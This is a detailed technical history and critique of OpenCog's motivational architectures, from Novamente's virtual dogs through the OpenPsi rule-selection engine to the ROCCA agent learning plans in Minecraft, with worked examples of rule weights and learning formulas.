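This is a motivational system, and as described, it passes the test of changing an internal state alone. If a dog's anger toward a stranger rises while everything else stays the same, barking becomes more likely. But it isn't Psi theory, because the AISB paper describes neither demands with target ranges nor modulators that change how the dog perceives or plans. In the published rules, sleepiness is the closest thing to one of Dörner's needs. The rule that a sleepy dog at home tends to sleep has a strength of 0.7.

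Goertzel, Pennachin and Araujo de Souza tried the system with dogs of different personalities. When an avatar attacked Diablo, an aggressive dog, he bit back at once. Bob, a purely fearful dog, ran away both times he was attacked. The developers also placed a new object, such as a stick or a ball, near some of the dogs. Maxie, whom they had made curious and fearless, left her owner to investigate it. Princess, who was curious but fearful, investigated only when her owner walked near the object. Sleepy, a very calm dog, ignored it even after the owner threw it, and rubbed against the owner's leg.

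The developers attribute these differences directly to the personality numbers, which a programmer assigns and which stay fixed. The differences are therefore good evidence that the settings mattered, but weaker evidence that a dog's changing emotions did. Maxie's response to attacks is better evidence for the role of emotions. She ran away the first time and bit back the second time, although her personality and the avatar's action were the same. Her state had probably changed, perhaps her anger toward the attacker. But the rules are probabilistic, so the difference could also have been chance, and one pair of attacks isn't enough to tell which.

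The developers acknowledged that they had not yet validated the system. They wrote in the AISB paper that the real test would come when ordinary users interacted with the animals, and that they planned to design objective measures of the animals' behavior. The release date kept changing. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) still lists the pet-control software as "to be launched in an online children's game in April 2010", eleven years after that date.

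### When OpenPsi replaced the dog rules

Early OpenCog used the same approach. *OpenCog*, a news article from around 2009, at the start of the project's second year of development, describes RexPets, which were pets for a virtual world called realXtend. Their untaught behavior came from individual personalities and from "uncertain logic rules" about basic dog behavior, which closely matches the system in the AISB paper.

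The clearest evidence for the order of events comes from a paper on the PetBrain, the OpenCog program that controlled later dogs in realXtend and in another virtual world, Multiverse. In *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues refer readers to the AISB paper for the dog's personality and emotion model. They call the PetBrain's motivational architecture "overly specialized" for a virtual dog and plan to replace it with one based on MicroPsi. They cite work from 2009, so the older system was still in place then. They also list ECAN, OpenCog's attention system, among the parts still missing from the PetBrain. The 2011 OpenPsi design depends on ECAN, so the PetBrain they describe could not have run that design as its developers described it.

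| Date | Software and setting | What chose untaught behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Virtual Animal Brain, in Second Life | Hard-coded probabilistic rules, emotions and fixed personality numbers |
| Around 2009 | RexPets, in realXtend | Personalities and uncertain logic rules about dogs |
| 2009 or soon after | PetBrain, in Multiverse and realXtend | A motivational system specialized for dogs, with a MicroPsi-based replacement planned |
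| 2011 | OpenPsi, for game characters including a dog | Demands, modulators and goals, according to the design |

OpenCog's virtual animals ran first on the dog rules and then on OpenPsi. The tricks that people taught them in Second Life and the contrast between Diablo and Bob belong to the earlier system and are not achievements of OpenPsi.

A person could also give the PetBrain's dog orders in English. If somebody said, "From here I can see a tree and a ball. Grab it," the program used its knowledge that a dog can't grab a tree to work out that "it" meant the ball, and the dog fetched it. The program had to identify the object, but the person had already chosen the action. The dog could also answer simple questions about its feelings, such as whether it was happy or afraid, by having the program search its stored statements for a match. A correct answer would show that the program could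 report an emotion variable, but not that the variable affected the dog's behavior.

### The experiments of 2012 and 2013

Zhenhua Cai ran the first tests of the Psi-based model as part of his doctoral work. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper on OpenCog's successor, dates his thesis to 2011 and describes its subjects as simple virtual agents that explored a 3D simulated world. Two journal papers followed, and their abstracts describe the results without giving numbers.

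In the abstract of their 2012 paper in *Cognitive Systems Research*, Cai and colleagues report several simulation experiments with agents controlled by the model. They conclude that the agents' emotions can emerge from interaction with the environment, without a script that specifies in advance when an agent will be afraid or content. They don't say in the abstract how many agents or runs they used, what they varied or how they measured emotions.

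Cai and colleagues then compared how the emotions changed with psychologist Marc Lewis's theory, which treats an emotional episode as a system moving from one fairly stable state to another. First, an event triggers the episode by disturbing the current state. During self-amplification, the feeling and the person's reading of the situation then strengthen each other. For example, somebody walking home at night hears a noise and becomes nervous, and the nervousness makes the next noise sound more threatening. Finally, during self-stabilization, the feeling and the interpretation settle into a combination that lasts for a while. The researchers reported "hints" of these three phases in their simulations.

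In their 2013 paper in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Cai and colleagues used OpenPsi to control a virtual robot in a Minecraft-inspired game world where players gather and place blocks. They ran three scenarios and judged that the robot's emotions fitted the circumstances "quite well". They again looked for Lewis's three phases and reported "evidences" of them, a stronger word than the "hints" they had reported the year before.

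In the 2013 abstract, only the scenario varies. Neither abstract mentions a run with the modulators switched off, a baseline agent, or ratings by people who didn't know which program they were watching. The 2013 abstract also doesn't specify who judged the fit. If the developers did, they knew what the robot was supposed to feel before they looked at the results.

A good fit means more when an emotion could easily have failed to fit. A program that picks one of five emotions at random for each of three scenarios would get all three right once in 125 tries on average (0.2³ = 0.008) if only one emotion counted as right each time. If a generous judge accepted three of the five, reasoning that a robot near an enemy might reasonably be afraid, angry or merely alert, the program would succeed more than once in five tries (0.6³ = 0.216). A judge who writes down the expected emotions beforehand can't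 accept extra ones after seeing the program's choices.

The three phases are a weak test for a similar reason, because very simple equations produce them. Suppose an emotion has an intensity *x* between 0 and 1, and at each step the program computes

new *x* = *x* + 0.8 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

While *x* is 0, it doesn't change. If some event then raises it to 0.05, the next values are 0.09, 0.15, 0.26, 0.41, 0.60, 0.79, 0.92 and 0.98. The event triggers the emotion, which builds on itself and levels off near its maximum. The equation is not OpenPsi's own, and it doesn't include demands, goals or a robot. So a curve of this shape is compatible with Lewis's theory, but it can't show that the rest of the theory describes how the agent works.

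### What an emotion curve reveals about action

The two studies were about modeling emotion. In both abstracts, Cai and colleagues conclude that their model is a promising approach to how emotions arise and change, but they don't claim that the emotions improved or determined the agent's choices. A plausible curve is a reasonable result for their purpose because it indicates that the internal values respond to events in a sensible direction, whereas urges that a programmer had set as constants would not change.

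A program can compute a label such as fear from the current urges and modulators and plot it as a curve without using it for anything else, so the curve doesn't show what the agent does with the values. The modulators might still influence the choice of action, or a developer might never have connected them to it.

Suppose a robot in a block world meets a monster. Its certainty falls, its fear value rises, and it runs away. If the programmer wrote a separate instruction to run whenever a monster comes within five blocks, without using the fear value, fear and running will still rise and fall together in every scenario the developers record.

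A fairly simple experiment could tell this robot from one that runs away because of its modulators. The developers would let the program calculate and record the modulators as usual, but give the part that chooses actions a constant value for each one, such as its average over earlier runs. Suppose the normal robot runs from the monster in 90 of 100 trials. If it still runs in 88 with the constants, the modulators had almost no influence on that choice, but if it runs in only 40, they had a great deal. The graph of fear might look convincing in either case. A similar experiment could hold the demands constant and let the modulators vary as usual, since the two have different jobs in OpenPsi.

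Later work on simulated characters shows that comparing versions of an agent is practical, and that convincing emotion and varied behavior do not always occur together. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes eight agents in a simple simulated town. Three evaluators scored several versions of the agents from 0 to 5, including a baseline and versions that each featured one component of the full design.

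| Version | Emotional naturalness | Behavioral diversity | Behavioral credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.65 | 2.73 | 4.21 |
| Emotion component | 4.36 | 2.88 | 4.37 |
| "Mind" component | 3.78 | 3.93 | 4.27 |
| Full design | 4.41 | 3.89 | 4.57 |

Compared with the baseline, the version with the emotion component gained 0.71 points for emotional naturalness and 0.15 for behavioral diversity. The "Mind" version gained 0.13 for emotional naturalness and 1.20 for diversity. These agents are not built on OpenPsi, only three evaluators rated them, and the ratings don't show what caused any single action. Still, an evaluation of emotional naturalness alone would have identified the emotion component as the main improvement and missed the "Mind" version's larger gain in diversity.

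## The later rule engine: how OpenPsi picks an action

Between about 2015 and 2019, OpenCog's developers rebuilt OpenPsi as a general engine for choosing among rules, and used it for the chat and movements of robot characters. Cai and colleagues had mainly recorded how an agent's emotions rose and fell, whereas the later code deals directly with choosing actions. The developers explained and argued about this code on the project's mailing list and on GitHub, where the code is hosted.

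### The parts of a rule

An OpenPsi rule still joins a context and an action to a goal. In the Atomspace, the rule is an ImplicationLink, a type of Atom that connects a condition to a consequence. The condition is an AndLink containing the context and the action, and the consequence is the goal. The truth value belongs to the ImplicationLink.

Linas Vepstas, one of the developers, posted a complete rule in *OpenPsi review* in 2016. It comes from OpenCog's chat system and originated in AIML, a markup language for chatbots. In plain English, its parts are:

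- Context: the person says "I am an astronaut", and the current topic is "astronaut".
- Action: ask what missions the person has been on, and store "astronaut" as the person's job and as the topic.
- Goal: the "AIML chat subsystem goal".
- Truth value: strength 1 (the action always works in this context), confidence 0.56.

The rule also names an "AIML chat demand", with a value of 0.97.

Dörner's creature needs water because its tank drains. A demand for chat could work the same way if silence lowered its level and conversation raised it, but the rule format doesn't require this. A programmer can enter any name as the goal, including the name of a piece of software, so a rule can have a goal and a demand that don't correspond to any need.

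The developers later changed how rules refer to demands. In *Unbound variable*, mhatta (2018) reported that a file of AIML rules would not load because OpenPsi no longer had the function "psi-demand". Amen Belayneh, who worked on OpenPsi, confirmed that the function was gone, along with others that the chat system used. Urges still affected which rule OpenPsi chose in 2019, but by then they belonged to the goals.

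An action can contain several steps. In one of Vepstas's examples, a robot responds to a kind remark by raising its arm, waving and saying "you're welcome". The robot can talk while it moves, but it has to raise the arm before it waves, so he argued that the whole response must be one rule. The robot's motives can then influence whether it performs the response, but a programmer has fixed the order of the steps.

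A plain ImplicationLink also doesn't represent time. Nil Geisweiller, a co-author of the 2011 paper, suggested a format with a time window. In his example, if the robot has a face in front of it and starts to interact with it, it will achieve the goal 1 to 20 seconds later, with a strength of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.8. The window would let a program distinguish a failed action from one that needs a few more seconds. Geisweiller meant the format for future use, since OpenCog had no working rules for reasoning about time in 2016.

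### From many rules to one action

A developer with the username leungmanhin described how OpenPsi selects a rule, in a discussion that began when a colleague, ferrouswheel (2019), in *Change OpenPsi rule definition*, asked for a new format. The steps are:

1. OpenPsi evaluates the contexts of all the rules.
2. It calculates a weight for each rule. The weight takes account of at least four things: whether the context holds, the rule's truth value, the rule's STI, and the urges of the goals that the rule could satisfy.
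3. It picks a rule, with better odds for those with higher weights.
4. It runs that rule's action, provided the context holds.

The description doesn't include a formula for the weight. The example below simply multiplies the four inputs, and both the formula and the numbers are invented:

weight = context × strength × STI × urge

chance of a rule = its weight / the total weight of all the rules

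Suppose a robot has goals for company, novelty and energy. A visitor is standing in front of it, it may have heard a strange noise, and its charger is within reach. Each of the four inputs ranges from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Context | Strength | STI | Urge | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| visitor in view ∧ greet → company | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 52.5% |
| strange noise ∧ turn toward it → novelty | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 22.5% |
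| charger in reach ∧ recharge → energy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 25.0% |

The robot will most likely greet the visitor. If its battery runs down until the energy urge is 0.85 and nothing else changes, recharging has a weight of 0.34 and a 53% chance of being chosen, while greeting drops to 33% and turning toward the noise to 14%. Changing one urge changed the most likely action, so this robot's demands govern its choice, even though it still greets the visitor one time in three.

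How much an urge influences the choice of action depends on how the program combines its inputs. If the program multiplies them, an urge of zero rules the action out. If it averaged them instead, a robot with no urge for company would still give greeting a weight of (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.55, and would greet people quite often, mainly because they were there.

An urge also doesn't affect the choice among rules that share a goal. Suppose three possible replies all serve the chat goal, and their weights before counting the urge are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A chat urge of *u* makes the weights 0.3*u*, 0.2*u* and 0.1*u*, so the chances are 50%, 33% and 17% for any *u* above zero. The urge can affect whether the robot talks or does something else, but the choice of reply depends on the other three inputs. A demand can influence what the robot says only if the possible replies serve different goals.

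None of the four inputs records what the agent did last. In the first version of the example, where greeting has a chance of 52.5%, the robot would pick greeting three times in a row only 14% of the time, even if nothing in the room or in its demands changed. Dörner's selection threshold would make the robot more persistent. The STI could have a similar effect if a rule kept some extra attention after running, but leungmanhin doesn't mention this.

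Evaluating every context is also slow. With almost 200,000 chat rules in the system, it took 15 minutes on Vepstas's laptop, so he wanted to discard most rules before evaluating any. OpenCog could already do this for sentences by using a DualLink, which finds the patterns that fit a given piece of data. If somebody says "I am an astronaut", the program retrieves only the rules that match those words. Vepstas hoped to use the rest of the context to filter rules in the same way. Goertzel suggested that, when a context has several conditions, the program should usually start with the one that is least often true, just as a search for documents about Belayneh's software should start with the rarer word, "Belayneh".

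These shortcuts are harmless if they discard only rules whose contexts fail, because those rules could not have run anyway. They are riskier with partial matches. Vepstas wanted the robot to obey "turn right" even if its speech recognition produced "gargle blarb turn right", and a strict filter would discard the correct rule before calculating its weight.

Geisweiller pointed to Thompson sampling as a different way of choosing. OpenCog's Unified Rule Engine (URE), which builds chains of inference, uses it to pick the next step. The program randomly draws a plausible value for each rule's strength, rather than using the strength directly, and takes the rule with the best draw. A rule that has worked 4 times out of 5 and one that has worked 80 times out of 100 both have a success rate of 0.8, but the draws for the first vary much more because there is less evidence for it. The first rule therefore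 gets tried occasionally even when a better-tested rule looks slightly better, and the program learns how well it works. ferrouswheel liked the idea of running OpenPsi on the URE but thought it was too big a task for the project at hand.

### Attention on goals and attention on rules

Goertzel's own scheme gives STI to goals, as the 2011 design did. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, an agent selects a motive by shifting STI among its goals. ECAN normally does this, but he adds that reasoning could also do it in an advanced system. For instance, an agent that had worked out that visitors come only in the morning might lower the STI of its goal of having company after lunch.

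In the engine that leungmanhin describes, the STI belongs to the rule, and the urge is a separate number that enters the weight directly. The urge can therefore have an effect without first having to gain attention. Because the weight is a product of its inputs, the greeting rule's weight is zero when there is nobody to greet, however strong the urge. This avoids the 2011 design's problem with the lonely agent in an empty world.

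OpenPsi multiplies the urge by the context and the rule's strength, which is roughly how Dörner's selector works. But OpenPsi only favors the largest product, while Dörner's selector always takes it. OpenPsi also chooses an action directly, whereas Dörner's creature first selects a motive and then looks for a route to its goal.

The two schemes can also overlap. If ECAN passed attention from urgent goals to the rules that serve them, the engine would count urgency twice. Doubling the energy urge would double the recharging rule's weight, and if the extra attention also doubled the rule's STI, the weight would quadruple. If no process updated the STI, it would be a fixed preference for some rules over others.

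In the *OpenPsi review* thread, Geisweiller thought that ECAN could also solve the problem of too many rules, because the program would evaluate only the rules that attracted attention by being related to the current context. Vepstas replied with the astronaut rule and asked how ECAN could pick it out from all the others. Geisweiller had an answer in principle, since the word "astronaut" could pass attention to the rules that contain it. But ECAN would need links from words to rules, and it would have to spread the attention quickly enough that the person didn't tire of waiting. For an exact match on a sentence, a DualLink is simpler.

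### Telling the context from the action

An AndLink is unordered, so even if a programmer writes the context before the action, a program that reads the rule from the Atomspace may find them reversed or mixed together. Vepstas complained about this in 2016. Goertzel suggested putting the context in one inner group and the steps of the action in another, but Vepstas pointed out that the two groups would themselves have no order. Geisweiller answered that a type of Atom called the ExecutionLink could mark the action. Vepstas accepted that this would work but found it inelegant, because a program would still have to inspect every part of the rule.

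The problem returned in 2019, when ferrouswheel found that OpenPsi kept its own index of rules, contexts and actions outside the Atomspace, which it used to identify the parts of each rule. The index caused errors when a program switched between Atomspaces, because it did not switch with them. Belayneh explained that without an index, OpenPsi would have to search for the parts of every rule on every cycle. Vepstas called it a "private-secret-list" that hid the information from every other component.

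The developers considered several replacements:

- A ListLink keeps its contents in order, and ferrouswheel proposed it first. Geisweiller objected because a list has no logical meaning, so PLN, OpenCog's reasoning system, couldn't reason about rules in that form.
- A SequentialAndLink is also ordered, and Vepstas suggested it. It produced an error when ferrouswheel tried it, because every part of such a link must yield a truth value and the action didn't.
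- Geisweiller preferred to wrap the action in a "do" predicate, an idea he took from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes seeing that something is the case from making it so.
- Belayneh suggested attaching labels for the context, action and goal to each rule as Values, a way of storing extra data on an Atom. OpenPsi would keep its fast lookup, and the labels would be in the Atomspace where other programs could read them.

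The choice of format doesn't alter any weights, so a robot with the private index would behave just like one with Belayneh's labels. The format does affect reasoning, which in Goertzel's design is supposed to derive subgoals and plans from the same knowledge that the agent acts on. A reasoner that can't distinguish "a visitor is here" from "greet the visitor" can't work out what the agent should do. The format also affects inspection, because someone reading the rules in the Atomspace doesn't see them in the form the selector uses.

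### Carrying a name from the context to the action

A useful rule often has to apply to people and things that its programmer didn't name. In the rule "If a face *X* is in view, greet *X*", *X* is a variable, and the action needs the value that the context supplies. OpenCog's pattern matcher normally finds that *X* is Maria and immediately runs the action with Maria in place of *X*, all in a single operation.

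OpenPsi can't do that, because it has to compare the rules before it acts. It evaluates the context of the greeting rule and finds Maria, then evaluates the context of every other rule, calculates the weights and chooses a rule. By then the operation that found Maria is over. According to leungmanhin, OpenPsi therefore keeps the values it found and passes them to the action when needed. He thought this might be the main reason the developers wrote part of OpenPsi in C++. Belayneh confirmed that OpenPsi stored the values in a cache.

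Other developers had a different impression. As ferrouswheel understood it, an action couldn't refer to the variables in its context at all, which he considered a rather severe limitation. Vepstas said that OpenPsi would accept variables in a context and then "probably generate garbage". Belayneh had worked on the code, so his confirmation is good evidence that the mechanism existed, but it doesn't show that it worked in every case. In one example from OpenPsi's tests, the action's variable matched nothing in the context.

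OpenPsi acts some time after it checks a context. Geisweiller noted that the system often has to assume the context will still hold when the action begins. If Maria leaves while the program is calculating weights, the robot greets an empty room. A person watching might think the robot was following a script, although it chose the greeting based on its urges before she left.

### One action in different contexts

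*OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect* questioned the idea that an action serves every goal its rules connect it with, whatever the context. The robot with the visitor shows how that assumption could distort a choice. Suppose it has two rules about greeting:

- friend in view ∧ greet → company
- stranger in view ∧ greet → novelty

In this example, a robot's urge for company is 0.1, its urge for novelty is 0.8, and the only person in the room is a friend. Greeting the friend gets an urge of 0.1 if the program counts only the goal of the rule that applies, but 0.9 if it adds the urges of both goals. In the second case, the robot would keep greeting the same friend because its urge for novelty is high. If the program then recorded both goals as achieved, the robot would stop looking for novelty without having found any.

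A program could avoid this by counting the novelty goal only when the second rule's context also holds. The issue report also included the question of whether the assumption came from Psi theory. Dörner's three-part units don't need it, because each has its own condition. A GitHub user replied without addressing the role of context, and advised against using the phrase "Psi theory" at all, on the grounds that OpenPsi was a mixture of two unrelated things.

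### Two programs under one name

Vepstas had made this criticism a year earlier, after *Can't find psi-run-per-demand and psi-step-per-demand* (CICS-Oleg, 2018) reported that OpenPsi's examples no longer ran. He thought OpenPsi consisted of a general system for selecting rules and planning, which determines how to reach a goal, and a model of human psychology, which determines what goals a person in a certain mood would have. He said the two were tangled together and that he and others had tried to separate them but had not finished. He also called the psychological model "very naive".

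Belayneh answered that the code was already split into two modules, "opencog openpsi" for selecting rules and "opencog openpsi dynamics" for the psychological variables. To prevent further confusion, he offered to rename the first module after Goal-Oriented Action Planning, a technique from the games industry, and to replace the word "demand" in it with "goal".

Vepstas replied eight months later that the documentation described a version of OpenPsi that no longer existed, and admitted that he had written it. He said the developers should move the dynamics module elsewhere if the rule selector could work without it. Otherwise, the two had not been fully separated.

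Belayneh's description of the code's layout doesn't answer Vepstas's question about dependence, because one module can call another even when the two are separate. A list of what the selector imports would have settled the question, but neither of them posted one. OpenCog's description of the code, which dates from 2021 or later, still calls OpenPsi a "mashup" and lists the separation as work to be done. This is only weak evidence against Belayneh, since the same page warns that much of the surrounding code is obsolete and some of it won't compile.

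Vepstas also thought OpenPsi's psychology was naive and its concept of emotion simply wrong. He may have been right, but a crude model can still control behavior. For example, representing energy as a single number that falls with use, and raising the urge to recharge as it falls, is poor psychology, but it would work well for timing the robot's recharging.

Planning was the weaker part of what Vepstas called the selection and planning system. He said that OpenPsi couldn't yet connect variables from one rule to the next, as a multi-step plan requires. He also thought it would be difficult to pursue several tasks at once, since a robot can stand on one leg while rubbing its belly but can't raise a hand and scratch its knee with the same hand. In the mailing-list thread *Goal Planning* (2020), Goertzel wrote that OpenPsi handled basic action selection but did no planning "except at the trivial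 level". An older planner, OCPlanner, had fallen out of use, and nothing had replaced it. For example, if the robot's charger were in the next room, the rule for recharging would not apply, and the urge for energy would have no effect unless somebody had written another rule for looking for the charger.

### Whether the selector read the modulators

After the split, the selector probably did not read any modulator directly. The four inputs that leungmanhin listed in 2019 do not include activation, resolution level or a selection threshold, and Belayneh had put the code that updates such variables in the other module. This evidence is not conclusive, because the list covers "at least a few things" and so may be incomplete, and nobody answered Vepstas's question about dependence.

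Even if the selector ignored modulators, they could still affect its choices through one of the four inputs, most easily the context. A programmer could store the current activation in the Atomspace and write a rule such as "activation is high ∧ visitor in view ∧ greet loudly → company". Activation would then affect only whether the robot greets people loudly. In Dörner's theory, a modulator changes the agent's whole manner of working, including actions that nobody had in mind when setting up the modulator. To get that effect from contexts, a programmer would have to add the condition to each rule that activation should influence.

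A modulator inside the selector could do it in one place, for example by raising every weight to a power *k* before the program works out the chances. The more single-minded the agent's state, the higher *k* would be. With *k* = 1, the robot in the first example greets the visitor 52.5% of the time. Raising *k* to 3 increases this to 84% without changing the robot's urges or rules.

That would fit the division between needs and modulators in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*. But the 2026 paper uses the name OpenPsi for the layer that updates the modulators in response to factors such as novelty, effort and risk, whereas Belayneh used it in 2018 for the module that selects rules. So saying that a robot "ran OpenPsi" could mean that it chose its actions based on urges, that it computed a set of moods, or both.

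## Whether the rules were learned

In OpenCog's design, an agent learns which action achieves which goal in which context. A programmer can also write the rules and their truth values by hand. The agent's demands might still determine which rule it uses, but the programmer has then decided what the agent can do about each demand and how reliable each action is.

### What an agent could learn, and with which tools

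A robot that meets visitors could learn in several ways:

- It could learn a truth value. If it greets 20 visitors and 11 stay to talk, the rule that greeting achieves company should have a strength of 0.55.
- It could learn a new rule, for example by noticing that visitors also stay when it tilts its head, a connection no programmer had made.
- It could compose rules into a plan. When its charger is in the next room, it could join a rule for getting through the door with the rule for recharging.

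A robot that learns only the truth values of its rules gets better at choosing among them, but it never adds a rule connecting a goal with an action that its programmer overlooked.

OpenCog's developers had three tools in mind for learning. The pattern miner, which is separate from the pattern matcher, searches stored data for recurring structures, so it could derive candidate rules from a record of what the agent did and what happened next. PLN, the reasoning system, could compute truth values from evidence and join rules into plans. MOSES, the program learner, could evolve the procedures that the rules call on. In *OpenPsi review*, Linas Vepstas also considered applying MOSES-like mutation and crossover to the rules themselves. For example, exchanging steps between two successful gesture sequences might produce a third.

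*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) contains a general version of this plan. A program mines its own history for patterns, uses them to estimate how likely an action is to bring a given amount of progress toward a goal, and sets the probability of choosing each action from those estimates. The scheme covers any process that must decide what to do next, including a reasoner choosing its next inference.

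The arithmetic for learning a truth value is simple. Geisweiller and Yusuf (2023), in *Probabilistic Logic Networks for Temporal and Procedural Reasoning*, give formulas that reduce to the following when the program is sure of its observations:

strength = times the goal followed / times the agent took the action in that context

confidence = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of observations, and *k* is a constant that sets how much evidence is needed for high confidence in a strength. In their example, *k* is 100, so 20 visitors give a confidence of 0.17, and 2,000 would give 0.95.

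### The exchange of June 2016

Vepstas asked on the mailing list how the system could learn and remember new behaviors, such as his example of a wave with a polite reply. Nil Geisweiller answered, "We're not there yet," and added that PLN, MOSES and the pattern miner would definitely do it.

Vepstas disagreed. "We're definitely there, and have been for not quite a year now," he wrote, pointing to a file called behavior.scm, which he described as full of such behaviors. In one of the robot's behaviors at the time, when somebody left the room, it glanced at where it had last seen the person, cleared a marker for the visible face and updated its record of the room.

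But programmers had written that file. Vepstas said part of it should be split into several OpenPsi rules, and he invited Geisweiller to think about how to rewrite it. Vepstas was right that OpenCog could store and run compound behaviors, but Geisweiller was talking about a system that acquires them, and the file was not evidence that OpenCog could do so.

Vepstas also asked whether a robot should wave hello while brandishing a knife. Geisweiller replied that if the robot had rules about waving knives, PLN could estimate how likely the combined action was to end badly. This too had to wait, because the developers hadn't finished the backward chainer, the part of the reasoner that starts from a conclusion and looks for what would support it. OpenCog also lacked rules for reasoning about time, without which it could hardly learn that one event tends to follow another. In the 2019 discussion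 that ferrouswheel started, Geisweiller still described temporal reasoning as something to come.

The truth values in the 2016 rules can wrongly suggest that a robot learned them from experience. The astronaut rule came from a chatbot, and its truth value is a constant in its text, so it almost certainly doesn't record any conversations with astronauts. By the formula above, with *k* at 100, a robot would have to ask 125 astronauts about their missions to reach the rule's confidence of 0.56.

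### A rule about eating batteries

At least one rule about a demand came from an OpenCog agent's own history. In *Pattern Mining for General Intelligence* (2012), O'Neill, Goertzel and colleagues describe Fishgram, an early pattern miner. They let OpenCog control a simulated robot for about five minutes in a small world with a house and some batteries. The resulting Atomspace contained 32 objects and 98 moments when something happened. Before Fishgram began its search, a separate step marked the times when the robot's energy goal had become better satisfied.

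Fishgram starts from single facts, such as "*X* is edible", and looks for pairs of facts about the same object. It then extends the pairs to larger groups, keeping those that occur often enough. One of the results, in plain notation, was:

*X* is edible ∧ *X* is a battery ∧ eat *X* → energy goal better satisfied

This has the form of an OpenPsi rule, and no programmer wrote it. But it did depend on the robot already having the concepts "edible" and "battery", and on the developers having told the program to watch for improvements in its goals.

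Fishgram also chose patterns by frequency, which O'Neill and colleagues recognize as a weakness. Breathing while typing is a frequent pattern, but only because people breathe all the time. Moving the hands while typing is more informative, because people often keep their hands still. A pattern miner that uses only frequency could give a robot many rules like the breathing one, and the robot would waste effort on actions that merely happened shortly before something good. The researchers planned to add a statistical measure of whether the parts of a pattern are actually related.

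O'Neill and colleagues present the battery rule as a sample of Fishgram's output. They don't report that the robot later used the rule or found energy more reliably than before. They would have had to compare the robot's behavior with and without the mined rules to show such an improvement.

In their discussions of 2016 and 2019, the developers don't mention any OpenPsi agent that acted on rules or truth values it had learned. There may have been one, since they were discussing particular problems in the code and didn't survey every project that used it. Novamente's virtual dogs had learned tricks from teachers, but under the older system of dog rules. The only documented evidence of learning within OpenPsi is therefore a mined rule with no reported effect on behavior.

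### How ROCCA learns and chooses

In a February mailing-list post, *Neural-symbolic approach to exploratory learning in MInecraft*, Goertzel (2022) said to expect reports from Geisweiller's group on simple learning in Minecraft. He described the work as a return to the block-world projects that OpenCog's developers had pursued in Hong Kong. The group's agent, ROCCA (Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent), can act in Minecraft and in OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for learning programs.

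In *Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent*, Geisweiller and Yusuf (2023) describe ROCCA as using a simplified OpenPsi, without the urges and modulators that came from MicroPsi. ROCCA was assembled separately, and OpenCog's list of components required to run it includes PLN and the pattern miner, but not MOSES or the code collection that contained OpenPsi.

ROCCA's rules have the familiar form, with a delay of *T* time steps added:

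context ∧ action → goal after *T* steps

The agent acquires and uses them in a loop:

1. It acts for a number of cycles, at first randomly, and records each observation, action and reward with its time.
2. It stops acting, and the pattern miner searches the record for regularities. One might be that going to the house while holding a key is followed, one step later, by being inside.
3. PLN calculates truth values and joins short rules into longer plans.
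4. The agent acts again, now guided by what it has learned.

ROCCA uses all three kinds of learning. The miner could in principle find long plans directly, but the number of observations it needs grows exponentially with the length of the plan. An agent choosing randomly among three actions performs any given sequence of three once in 27 attempts on average, and any given sequence of five once in 243. Faster computers don't help, because the agent has to carry out each attempt. Some useful sequences may never occur, but reasoning lets ROCCA estimate the value of a plan it has never carried out.

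To join two rules, PLN uses a standard formula from probability. If event *Q* may follow *P*, and *R* may follow *Q*, then

P(*R* | *P*) = P(*R* | *Q*) × P(*Q* | *P*) + P(*R* | not *Q*) × P(not *Q* | *P*)

In an example from the companion paper on PLN, *Q* follows *P* half the time and *R* follows *Q* 30% of the time. The overall probability is 0.5 for *Q* and 0.2 for *R*, so *R* must occur 10% of the time when *Q* doesn't. The chance that *P* leads to *R* is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2.

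This calculation assumes that, given whether *Q* happened, it makes no difference how the agent got there. That assumption is often harmless in a simple world, but it would fail if the route to the house woke a monster. The agent would then arrive at the door as planned, but with the monster behind it.

When ROCCA acts, it retrieves the rules that serve its goal and keeps those whose contexts currently hold. It combines them into an estimate for each action and chooses by Thompson sampling, the method of random draws that Geisweiller had suggested for OpenPsi. Geisweiller and Yusuf illustrate this with two actions, one with a strength of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, the other with a strength of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.1. With *k* at 100, these confidences correspond to about 900 observations of the first action and 11 of the second. The first action's true success rate is almost certainly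 close to 0.6, while the second's could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. By their formulas, the program picks the first action about one time in four.

When the chosen plan has several steps, ROCCA runs only the first and then observes the world again, so it can choose a different plan if that step goes wrong.

ROCCA does not learn its method of choosing actions. OpenCog describes the decision module as "hardwired" and heavily inspired by OpenPsi. OpenCog also says that the pattern miner does most of the learning in practice, and that PLN does the planning.

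### The key, the house and the diamonds

Geisweiller and Yusuf tested ROCCA in a small Minecraft world with a locked house full of diamonds and a key nearby. The agent had to fetch the key, unlock the house and take a diamond, for which it received a reward. It acted for 50 cycles without prior knowledge, spent a few hours learning, and then acted for another 50.

Among the rules it could mine was that going to the house while holding the key leads to being inside, with a strength of 0.833. Five successes in six attempts would give that figure. The confidence was only 0.007. (Six attempts would give 0.06 with *k* at 100, so the experiment probably used a larger *k*.) PLN joined this rule to one about fetching the key, and continued until it had a complete plan:

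outside the house ∧ go to the key, then the house, then the diamonds → reward after 3 steps

This plan also had a strength of 0.833 and a confidence of 0.005. A strength below 1 is reasonable, since some actions in this world can fail.

The agent collected a total reward of about 5 in the first 50 cycles and two to four times as much in the second 50, depending on the random seed and other settings. Geisweiller and Yusuf add that the reward rate keeps rising if the agent continues, because its confidence grows and it spends less time exploring.

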